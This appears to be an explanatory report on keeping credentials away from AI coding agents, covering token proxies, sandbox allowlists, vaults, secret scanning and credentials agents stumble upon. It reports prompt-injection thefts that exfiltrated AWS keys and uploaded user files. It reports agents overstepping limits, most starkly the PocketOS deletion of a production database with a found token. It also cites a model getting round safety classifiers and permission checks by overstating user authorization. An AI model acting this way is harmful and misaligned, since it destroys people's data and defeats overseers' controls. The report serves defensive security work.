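Expiry doesn't stop a thief who acts quickly, so the argument for limited access also needs premise P4, that nobody can take the credential and use it elsewhere. Binding a token to a key in a security chip would come close to satisfying P4, but GitHub and many other services accept plain bearer tokens. For those services, a company can keep the token away from the agent. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses it can reach, and a program outside the sandbox adds the token to the agent's requests.

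### Stealing a credential and misusing it in place

An attacker who hijacks an agent can copy its credential and use it without the agent. Without a copy, the attacker has to misuse the credential through the agent and loses access when the agent's session ends.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a theft that a researcher staged inside the company in February 2026 by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told the agent to read the employee's AWS keys and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the keys in 24 of 25 runs.

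Claude resists prompt injection much better. On one benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the rate rose to only 5% or 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. But in the staged theft, the instructions came from the user, so there was little to mark them as an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network could have stopped the theft.

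The Invariant Labs demonstration was misuse in place. The attacker never got the owner's GitHub token, so P4 was true throughout, but the attack still worked.

### How a proxy adds the secret

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends putting a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the agent and the services it uses. In the build repair, the agent could download code this way:

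1. The company gives the GitHub token to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The agent's git program, which downloads and uploads code, sends a request without the token.
3. The proxy identifies the session and checks whether the company's policy allows this request.
4. The proxy adds the token and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. GitHub returns the code. The proxy passes it to the agent and logs the request.

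The proxy keeps the real token outside the sandbox, so a hijacked agent could search every file and environment variable there without finding it. Some programs refuse to start without a token, so the sandbox may contain a placeholder that the proxy swaps for the real one. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't log in to anything with it. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes this setup for agents on Google's Gemini service, where GitHub's command-line tool gets the word "dummy" as its token.

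Several sandbox vendors have built in a version of this pattern. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the developer's machine that overwrites the credentials in each request. Vercel and Cloudflare (2026) add credentials as requests leave the sandbox.

Encryption complicates the fourth step. Most requests to web services are encrypted end to end, so an ordinary proxy can see where a request is going but can't add a token to it. One solution is for the proxy to decrypt the request, add the token and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox then have to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything they send. The other solution is to give the agent a tool that asks a service outside the sandbox to make the request. This avoids decrypting traffic, but somebody has to build a tool for each job.

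Programs can also bypass a proxy. Many follow the computer's proxy settings, but the built-in web request function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. Anthropic describes a sandbox whose only network connection is a local channel to the proxy, so a program that ignores the settings can't reach anything.

### Where five systems keep the secret

Companies have built this separation in different ways. Claude Code on the web and Codex cloud run coding agents on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, respectively. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs agents that its customers define. OpenAI's employees also use Codex on their own machines. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) presents an open-source platform that companies can run themselves.

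| System | Where the secret is while the agent works | What could still read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the web | Anthropic's servers, outside the session's virtual machine | Anthropic's proxy |
| Claude Managed Agents | A vault outside the sandbox | Anthropic's proxy |
| Codex on OpenAI employees' machines | The operating system's keyring | Codex, and possibly other programs the employee runs |
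| Codex cloud | Nowhere in the sandbox, if setup left no copy | The setup script, which runs before the agent |
| Agyn | The container of the tool server that needs it | That tool server's code |

#### Claude Code on the web

Each session runs in its own virtual machine. Git in the virtual machine holds a narrow credential for Anthropic's git proxy, which exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token.

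When the product launched in October 2025, the proxy also checked that the agent was uploading only to the branch (a separate line of changes to the code) configured for the session, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The same limit appears in an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Configure cloud environments*, but not in the current version, *Cloud environments*. The proxy still refuses to delete branches, but it no longer limits which ones the agent can update. Anthropic tells customers to set those limits on GitHub.

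The token is as hard to steal as before, but a hijacked agent may be able to do more with it. If the company hasn't protected its main branch on GitHub, the build agent could write to it directly, without the review a pull request would get.

The proxy restricts GitHub API requests to repositories attached to the session. It also blocks GitHub's GraphQL API, so some standard commands for pull requests and issues fail.

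For other services, a customer can store a "network secret", which the proxy adds to requests to the addresses the customer lists. This keeps the secret out of the agent's reach but creates standing access, because the secret works in every session that uses the same environment, whoever starts it, until someone deletes it. If the customer instead puts a token in an ordinary environment variable, anyone who uses the environment, including the agent, can read it.

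According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, companies can also run these sessions on their own servers, but must then supply the git credentials and isolation themselves.

#### Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic first kept each managed agent and its credentials in a single container, an isolated package of software. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the credentials. An attacker with those credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

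Anthropic moved the tokens into a vault. It thought the obvious remedy, narrower tokens, relied too much on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with them. When the agent calls a tool, a proxy receives a token for the session, finds the matching credential in the vault and uses it to contact the outside service.

For git, the service instead downloads each repository with that repository's token when the sandbox starts, then sets up git so that the agent can upload changes. Anthropic describes "wiring" the token into the repository's remote, the setting for where git sends changes. In an ordinary setup, this would leave the token in a text file that the agent can read.

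*Managed Agents*, a developer reference file in a public code package, describes a safer arrangement in which a proxy adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox, so the token never enters the container. A customer can check this by looking for the token in the git settings of a test session.

The vault protects credentials from the agent better than it protects them from colleagues. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* states that stored credentials belong to a shared workspace. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by hi120ki from April 2026, describes how Bob can start a session with Alice's vault and have the agent read and edit Alice's documents. Bob never sees Alice's token, but the agent becomes a confused deputy, using Alice's access on Bob's behalf. hi120ki's solution is to let only administrators into the console and give everyone else a page where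 they can register only their own credentials.

#### Codex on a laptop and in the cloud

OpenAI stores the credentials for Codex and its tool servers in the operating system's keyring, a password store that encrypts its contents on disk. An agent therefore won't find them by reading configuration files. But another program running under the same account may be able to request them from the keyring, depending on the operating system and its settings.

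OpenAI also lets some read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval. One of its published rules covers commands that begin with `kubectl get`, which look up information in Kubernetes, a system for running a company's services. Kubernetes can also store passwords, and `kubectl get` can print them if the employee's account has permission to see them. The rule could therefore expose a secret to the agent even when the keyring is working properly.

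Codex cloud runs a task in two phases. First, a setup script can use secrets and the internet to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the customer allows network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This suits a project that needs a password only to download private packages, but it wouldn't suit a build agent that has to fetch new logs from a protected store halfway through a repair.

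A setup script can also leave secrets behind. If it saves a password in a configuration file, removing the original secret doesn't delete the copy. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that Codex keeps the prepared container for up to 12 hours and that, for business customers, colleagues who use the same environment share it. One script could therefore expose a password to several people's agents. Ordinary environment variables are also the wrong place for a password, because they stay available for the whole task.

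#### Agyn

Agyn runs each tool server in its own container beside the agent's. The containers have separate files and processes, and each secret goes only to the container that needs it. A malicious GitHub tool server can misuse the GitHub token but can't read the database password in another container.

This limits the damage from one bad server, but it leaves a real secret with code that a stranger may have written. A proxy could keep the secret away from both the agent and the tool server.

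Agyn also gives each agent a temporary certificate that identifies it to other services, and deletes that identity when the agent stops. By default, an agent stops after five idle minutes. Benkovich and Valkov present Agyn as the only one of five platforms with all seven features they looked for, including credential isolation. They built Agyn and chose the features, and their paper reports no attacks on it, so the comparison is better evidence of its design than of how well it withstands an attacker.

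### What a hijacked agent can still do through the proxy

A proxy adds the token to any request its policy allows, including harmful ones. Suppose the company stores the senior developer's GitHub token in a proxy that forwards any request to GitHub. The build agent never holds the token, but it can still read all 50 repositories. An attacker who hijacks the agent can read them too, until the session ends.

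The company can narrow this access in the token or at the proxy, using the levels of scope described earlier. A limit in the token still applies if the proxy has a bug, while the proxy can enforce finer limits than the service offers, such as letting the agent read only the log of the failed build. Using both is safer, but the company has to set up each one. hi120ki points out that Anthropic's vault can't narrow a stored token. If a Slack token can read and post messages, the agent's tools can use it for both unless the company limits the tools separately.

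The setup instructions can encourage broad tokens too. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* advises customers to use the minimum permissions but lists the very broad classic `repo` scope as a requirement for downloading private code. The developer reference file lists a much narrower alternative, a fine-grained token that can only read a repository's contents.

Anthropic's argument for moving tokens out of the sandbox to prevent theft is convincing, because it is hard to predict everything an attacker could do with even a limited token. But it is also hard to predict what a capable model might do with permission to write to a repository, and sending the agent's requests through a proxy that hides the token doesn't make that permission any safer.

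A credential behind a well-configured proxy can therefore nearly satisfy P4, with much less effort than fitting permissions to each task. Satisfying P4 confines a hijacking to the agent's own session, where the company can limit, record and stop what the attacker does.

### Why the sandbox needs a list of allowed addresses

Some valuable material has to be inside the sandbox, such as the code that the build agent must read and repair. A hijacked agent could send that code to an attacker without stealing any credential. Companies therefore pair the proxy with a network allowlist, which specifies the addresses that programs in the sandbox may contact.

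Limits on an agent's file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with an open network could send out any private keys it can read, while one with free access to files could change the system's settings to give itself an open network. An agent sandboxed within both limits also needs to ask permission less often. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

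The list must also control where the proxy sends the secret. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (June 2026) introduced vault storage for keys that command-line tools use. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and the service replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. A customer can limit this replacement to certain addresses, but Anthropic also offers a setting that allows it for any address the sandbox can reach.

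If the customer also leaves the network open, which hi120ki reported was the default in April, this setting could let an attacker get the real key even though it was never in the sandbox. A hijacked agent could send the placeholder to the attacker's server, and the service would put the real key in the request on the way.

#### Leaks through an approved address

Anthropic learned that an allowlist can fail even when it works as designed. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses. One of these is Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run.

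An outside party reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account, so the attacker didn't need to steal a credential. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because the destination address was on its allowlist.

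Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. It now considers each entry a "capability grant", since allowing an address allows everything someone can do there. To fix the problem, it added a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works from inside the virtual machine.

By this standard, many common allowlists are permissive. The default list for Claude Code on the web has more than 100 entries, so that agents can download packages and use cloud tools. One entry covers every address ending in `amazonaws.com`, which includes storage that any AWS customer, including an attacker, can rent. Anthropic runs a security proxy meant to block malicious requests, but it would have to distinguish an attacker's storage from the company's own. A company can turn off the default list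 and allow only the addresses it needs, but some downloads will then fail.

A reviewer could easily overlook two other network routes. When a customer adds a network secret, sessions can generally reach the addresses it applies to, even if the allowlist would otherwise block them. Claude Code can also contact Anthropic's service when a customer has disabled network access, and Anthropic warns that data may leave that way.

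OpenAI's network policy for its employees' use of Codex allows expected addresses, blocks some known ones, such as a text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Approval lets developers keep working when a project needs a new address, but it relies on the judgment of the person or automatic reviewer who decides.

An attacker who controls a domain name on the list can change which computer it leads to after the proxy has checked it. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises companies that expect such attacks to add lower-level network controls.

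### The proxy as a target

A proxy that holds every credential is a valuable target for attackers, as is a gateway for tools. If the proxy decrypts traffic, whoever controls it can also read the code and data passing through.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a company should be wary of writing its own proxy. The standard software that isolates Anthropic's agents has held up, but the allowlist proxy Anthropic built itself failed. A new proxy hasn't been tested by years of attacks, as standard isolation software has. Existing programs such as Envoy can add credentials to requests, but the company still has to write the policy, which can contain mistakes.

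As with gateways, running several proxies limits what an attacker would gain from compromising one. The build agents' proxy could hold only GitHub and build-log tokens, while another holds the production database's password. Using short-lived tokens also limits what an attacker would gain.

The proxy also has to recognize its callers, which usually means giving the sandbox another credential. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a token limited to one session, which Anthropic can revoke without logging the user out. If a proxy accepted such a token from anywhere on the internet, a thief could use the proxy remotely, and P4 would fail again. The proxy should therefore accept each session's token only from that session's sandbox.

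Isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Companies install security software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs, but it can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterward, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Because every request passes through the proxy, its log can fill some of the gap. But when a hijacked agent uses a permission it has, the log shows only a successful, authorized request, so only someone who knows what the agent was supposed to be doing can recognize the attack.

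## Credentials the agent finds for itself

Premise P1 in the argument for limited access is that the agent can act only through access the company issued to it. The other premises depend on P1, because a narrow, short-lived token does little to restrict the build agent if the agent can also read a configuration file containing the developer's 90-day token for 50 repositories.

### Granted access and effective access

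Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as all the operations, on any resource, that it can cause a company's systems to perform at a given moment, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. Here E is that set of operations, and G is the set of permissions the issuer has granted. P1 holds if E contains nothing outside G. In the example, G covers one repository and the build logs, but E includes 49 more repositories.

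An issuer can count only G. This count errs on the side of caution by including permissions the agent never uses, but if the agent finds another credential, the count is too low and the issuer can't detect this. Parkinson and colleagues exclude credentials "missing from the declared deployment" from their threat model, so their limits on a hijacked agent hold only where P1 holds.

The access outside G usually comes from four places.

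| Source | How the agent uses it | Why the issuer may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Files and environment variables | It reads a key while looking for settings | Somebody pasted the key in by hand |
| Signed-in command-line tools | It runs the tool, which supplies the login | The requests look like the developer's |
| Tokens kept by tool servers | It reads a local server's settings and calls the service directly | The server's tool list hasn't changed |
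| Browser sessions | It controls a browser where the developer is signed in | The website sees the developer's usual session |

An agent may also borrow another agent's access, as Anthropic's incident agent did over Slack.

Coding agents have created some new places where keys can be found. Many projects contain an instruction file for agents, and developers sometimes paste live keys into it. Radware's *The New .env* reports finding production database passwords in such files. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation, so a search of the usual setup guides would have missed it.

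Claude Code's permission prompts can also cause API keys to be saved. According to *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, choosing "allow always" saves the exact command, including any API key in it, in a hidden settings file in the project folder.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car-rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's production database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

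The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it in a single web request to Railway. The request deleted the volume, which held production data, in nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) confirms that the agent used a "long-lived account-scoped token" from a developer's machine.

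Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that tokens can be limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token can be narrowed to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and led users toward more access than they needed.

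Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. Crane needed to limit which actions a token allowed, and the limits Abdelwahab describes only cover where it works. If the domains belonged to the production service, a token for that project and environment might still have been able to delete the production database. Railway mentions detailed permissions for outside applications that act for a user, but a developer making a token for a command-line tool would be unlikely to look there.

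Crane also believed that the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer about recovery. Railway later recovered everything. Abdelwahab said that the company keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

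Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through its website already could be. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's reply as an admission of some responsibility. The 48-hour delay would have protected PocketOS however the agent got its token, so it is useful even when P1 is false. It wouldn't help if an agent copied the data instead of deleting it.

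Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's own tool server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on disk. Those limits apply only to calls made through the server, and the PocketOS agent called the API directly.

Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", in which it admitted breaking its rules. Language models readily apologize when asked to explain a disaster, so the confession isn't good evidence of why the agent acted. It does quote one of the rules, which prohibited destructive *git* commands, but the agent had deleted the volume with `curl`, a program for sending web requests.

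### Looking for settings and finding passwords

The PocketOS agent searched for a token, but an agent can also expose credentials without looking for them. In the November 2026 case mentioned earlier, a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file leaked live passwords from the computer's environment variables. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, also describes an assistant that read entire configuration files across ten sessions and exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. According to the report, agents ignored past warnings because they lacked "institutional memory".

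The article is tagged with the name of a security product, NordLayer AI Scout, so a vendor may well have supplied the story. The mechanism is still plausible, because printing every environment variable is a normal way to find a missing setting, and the output often contains passwords.

An agent can use a signed-in command-line tool without seeing a secret. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes an engineer at a customer of HYPR, an identity company, who was doing design work with an agent. The agent needed details about the customer's AWS systems. The engineer had already signed in to AWS's command-line tool, so the agent started running commands with it without being told to. HYPR's gateway detected and blocked the commands, which weren't destructive. The anecdote comes from the launch of a HYPR product, but an agent could do the same with any developer's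 signed-in tool.

A much larger leak shows that agents can use access the company never issued, including an employee's own account. Glow, a security company, counted over 13,000 internal company screenshots on public GitHub pages. The developers involved worked at more than 300 organizations, and the images included customer billing records and a payments console. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, traces the leak to a missing feature in GitHub's command-line tool, which couldn't attach an image to a pull request. When developers asked for before-and-after screenshots of a change, the agents created public repositories, put the images there and linked to them.

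In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's personal username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub organization would have missed nearly all of these repositories. The agents didn't steal anything. Many of their owners probably thought of the signed-in tool as a way to reach the company's code, but it also let the agent publish files from an account that the company didn't control.

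### What Anthropic has seen in its own models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that reports the model's safety tests, also covers its use inside the company. Monitoring there caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, the model started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

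That rate is low, but a coding task can take many responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and responses were independent, a task with 100 responses would have about a 1% chance of at least one such event (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). The true chance could be much lower because 0.01% is an upper limit, although monitoring may also miss some cases. The observations concern permission checks rather than credentials the agent finds, but they are relevant to P1 because a sub-agent without those checks can do more than its parent was allowed to.

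The people running an agent are sometimes wrong about what it can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

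These incidents don't show how often an ordinary coding agent would do this, since hacking was the assigned task and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. Such incidents can also be hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

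### Which property would have prevented each case

| Case | Narrower scope | Expiry | Keeping the secret outside the sandbox | No usable credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, if the token could only change domains | Yes, if the token had already expired | Only if the proxy also refused deletions | Yes |
| Missing configuration file | No, but the passwords would open less | No, but the passwords would soon stop working | Yes | Yes |
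| Signed-in AWS tool | Only if it excluded what the agent looked up | No, because the engineer was signed in | Only if the proxy refused the commands | Yes |
| Screenshots | Yes, if the login couldn't create public repositories | No, because the login was in use | Only if the proxy refused to create them | Yes, for this route |

Expiry looks more useful here than against fast attackers, because the credentials an agent finds are often left over from earlier work. If PocketOS's domain token had lasted only an hour, it would probably have expired before the agent found it.

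Removing the credential works in every row because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the agent will try. It also has the most obvious drawback. The engineer's agent needed information about AWS, and without any access it would have had to ask.

### Machines without the developer's keys

The most direct remedy is to run the agent on a separate machine that starts empty. The company copies in the repository and build tools, issues the agent its own narrow token, and leaves out the developer's home folder, browser and signed-in programs. It discards the machine after the task, so nothing the agent saved there carries over to the next one.

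An agent on a clean machine can still find secrets in the repository. If a developer has pasted a database password into the agent's instruction file, every machine that downloads the repository will have the password too. Build servers also need to be cleared of secrets. GitGuardian studied 6,943 machines infected in an attack called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets, almost five per machine. Of those machines, 59% were automated build machines rather than personal laptops. Moving an agent from a laptop to an existing build server might therefore just give it access to different credentials.

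A developer can also expose their own credentials to an agent by connecting to the machine it runs on. Huang (2026), in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, gave an agent only a scoped GitHub token and turned off the forwarding of SSH keys, another way to log in. Huang then asked the agent to download an unrelated private repository. The download failed, as Huang expected, but the error message showed that git had tried to connect to a local channel created by the code editor VS Code. VS Code uses such channels to share the developer's GitHub login with programs in its terminal. The connection was refused that time, but git might have received the login if the editor had been connected.

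Huang's test is easy to copy. A company can try to open a repository, a database and a cloud account that the task doesn't need from inside the agent's session, and every attempt should fail. It should repeat the test while a developer is connected, since that may change the result. The test measures E directly, at least for the systems it includes.

### Scanning and retiring secrets

Secret scanners search code and files for text that looks like a credential. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, offers plugins for several coding agents that scan each prompt and file before the model receives it. If the scanner recognizes a key, it blocks the prompt or file on the developer's machine. Such a plugin could have stopped the PocketOS agent when it opened the file with the token.

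A scanner has to recognize the secret, though. An ordinary-looking database password is harder to spot than a key with a distinctive prefix, and Heaton notes that scanners don't look inside screenshots. Scanning the model's input also wouldn't catch a script that reads a password and logs in without showing the password to the model, or a command-line tool that supplies its own login.

Once a scanner finds a key, the company has to retire it at the service that accepts it, not just delete it from the file. To do this cautiously, the company can list the active tokens, ask each owner what their tokens are for, replace the broad ones, and disable the unused ones before deleting them. If disabling a token breaks something, the company can turn the token back on while it finds the cause.

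This works even if nobody knows where all the copies are. But reviews that look only for unused tokens would miss cases like PocketOS's if the token was still being used for domain changes. The reviewer would have had to notice that the token could also delete databases, which Crane hadn't noticed when creating it.

### Why a list of forbidden commands is weak

Many companies tell agents which commands not to run. If the rule is only text in the model's instructions, the model may not follow it. HYPR's chief executive, quoted by Smith, calls such instructions "non-deterministic". Crane concludes that the limits have to be in the systems the agent calls. A rule enforced by a gateway or by the program running the agent is stronger, because that software can block a command the model issues.

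Even a company that enforces a list of forbidden commands has to anticipate each way of doing the damage. If it forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, it also has to account for `find` and Python, which can delete files too. PocketOS would have needed a rule about `curl`. Forbidding `curl` altogether would block many harmless requests, and forbidding only commands that contain `volumeDelete` would not block the same request sent from a script file.

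HYPR's gateway caught the AWS commands because they were recognizable in the agent's tool call. A Python program can use the same login through AWS's code library without running the AWS command-line tool, so a rule that matches the tool's name would not block the program.

A list of allowed commands is safer, because the agent can't run a command that nobody thought of. It works well for an agent that only needs to run the tests and read the logs. For general coding, though, the list will usually include a programming language, so the agent can write a program to do most of what the list leaves out. Command rules still help prevent common mistakes, and a refused command in the log may be the first sign that an agent has found a credential. But they don't make P1 true, because the credential is still there and still works.

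### The objection from old company networks

A company with 20 years of software can't realistically find every secret. It may have passwords in old scripts, accounts that several teams share, and systems that accept only a permanent password. It may not know about all its agents either. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and bypass device and identity controls. Narrow credentials might seem pointless if the other premises depend on P1 and P1 is never completely true.

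As the objection says, a company with an old network can't prove P1 for all of it. But P1 can be true of one agent's session without being true of the whole network. A found credential is dangerous only if the agent can use it and reach a service that accepts it. Suppose dozens of scripts contain the password to an old finance system. The company may never find them all, but it can run the build agent on a machine with no network connection to the finance system. The agent then can't log in, even if it finds the password.

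Even with the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the password to someone who can reach the finance system. The limit also doesn't protect services the agent needs to reach, so a forgotten GitHub token remains dangerous to a company whose agents have to use GitHub.

A partial cleanup helps most when it starts with the most powerful credentials. Suppose an agent can reach ten forgotten keys. Nine give access to test systems, where misuse would cost $10,000 per key, and one gives access to the customer database, where misuse would cost $10 million. Removing the nine test keys would cut the possible loss from $10.09 million to $10 million, while removing only the database key would cut it to $90,000. The test keys are still worth removing, because an agent that is only trying to finish its task may use whichever key it finds first.

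To set these priorities, the company has to know which keys exist, but it won't know about every gap. It can look for unknown gaps by leaving bait keys that grant no access in places where an agent has no reason to look, as CyberDesserts did with thieves. If someone or something tries to use one, the company learns that the place is within reach. An unused bait key is much weaker evidence that the place is out of reach, because the agent may have found a real key first.
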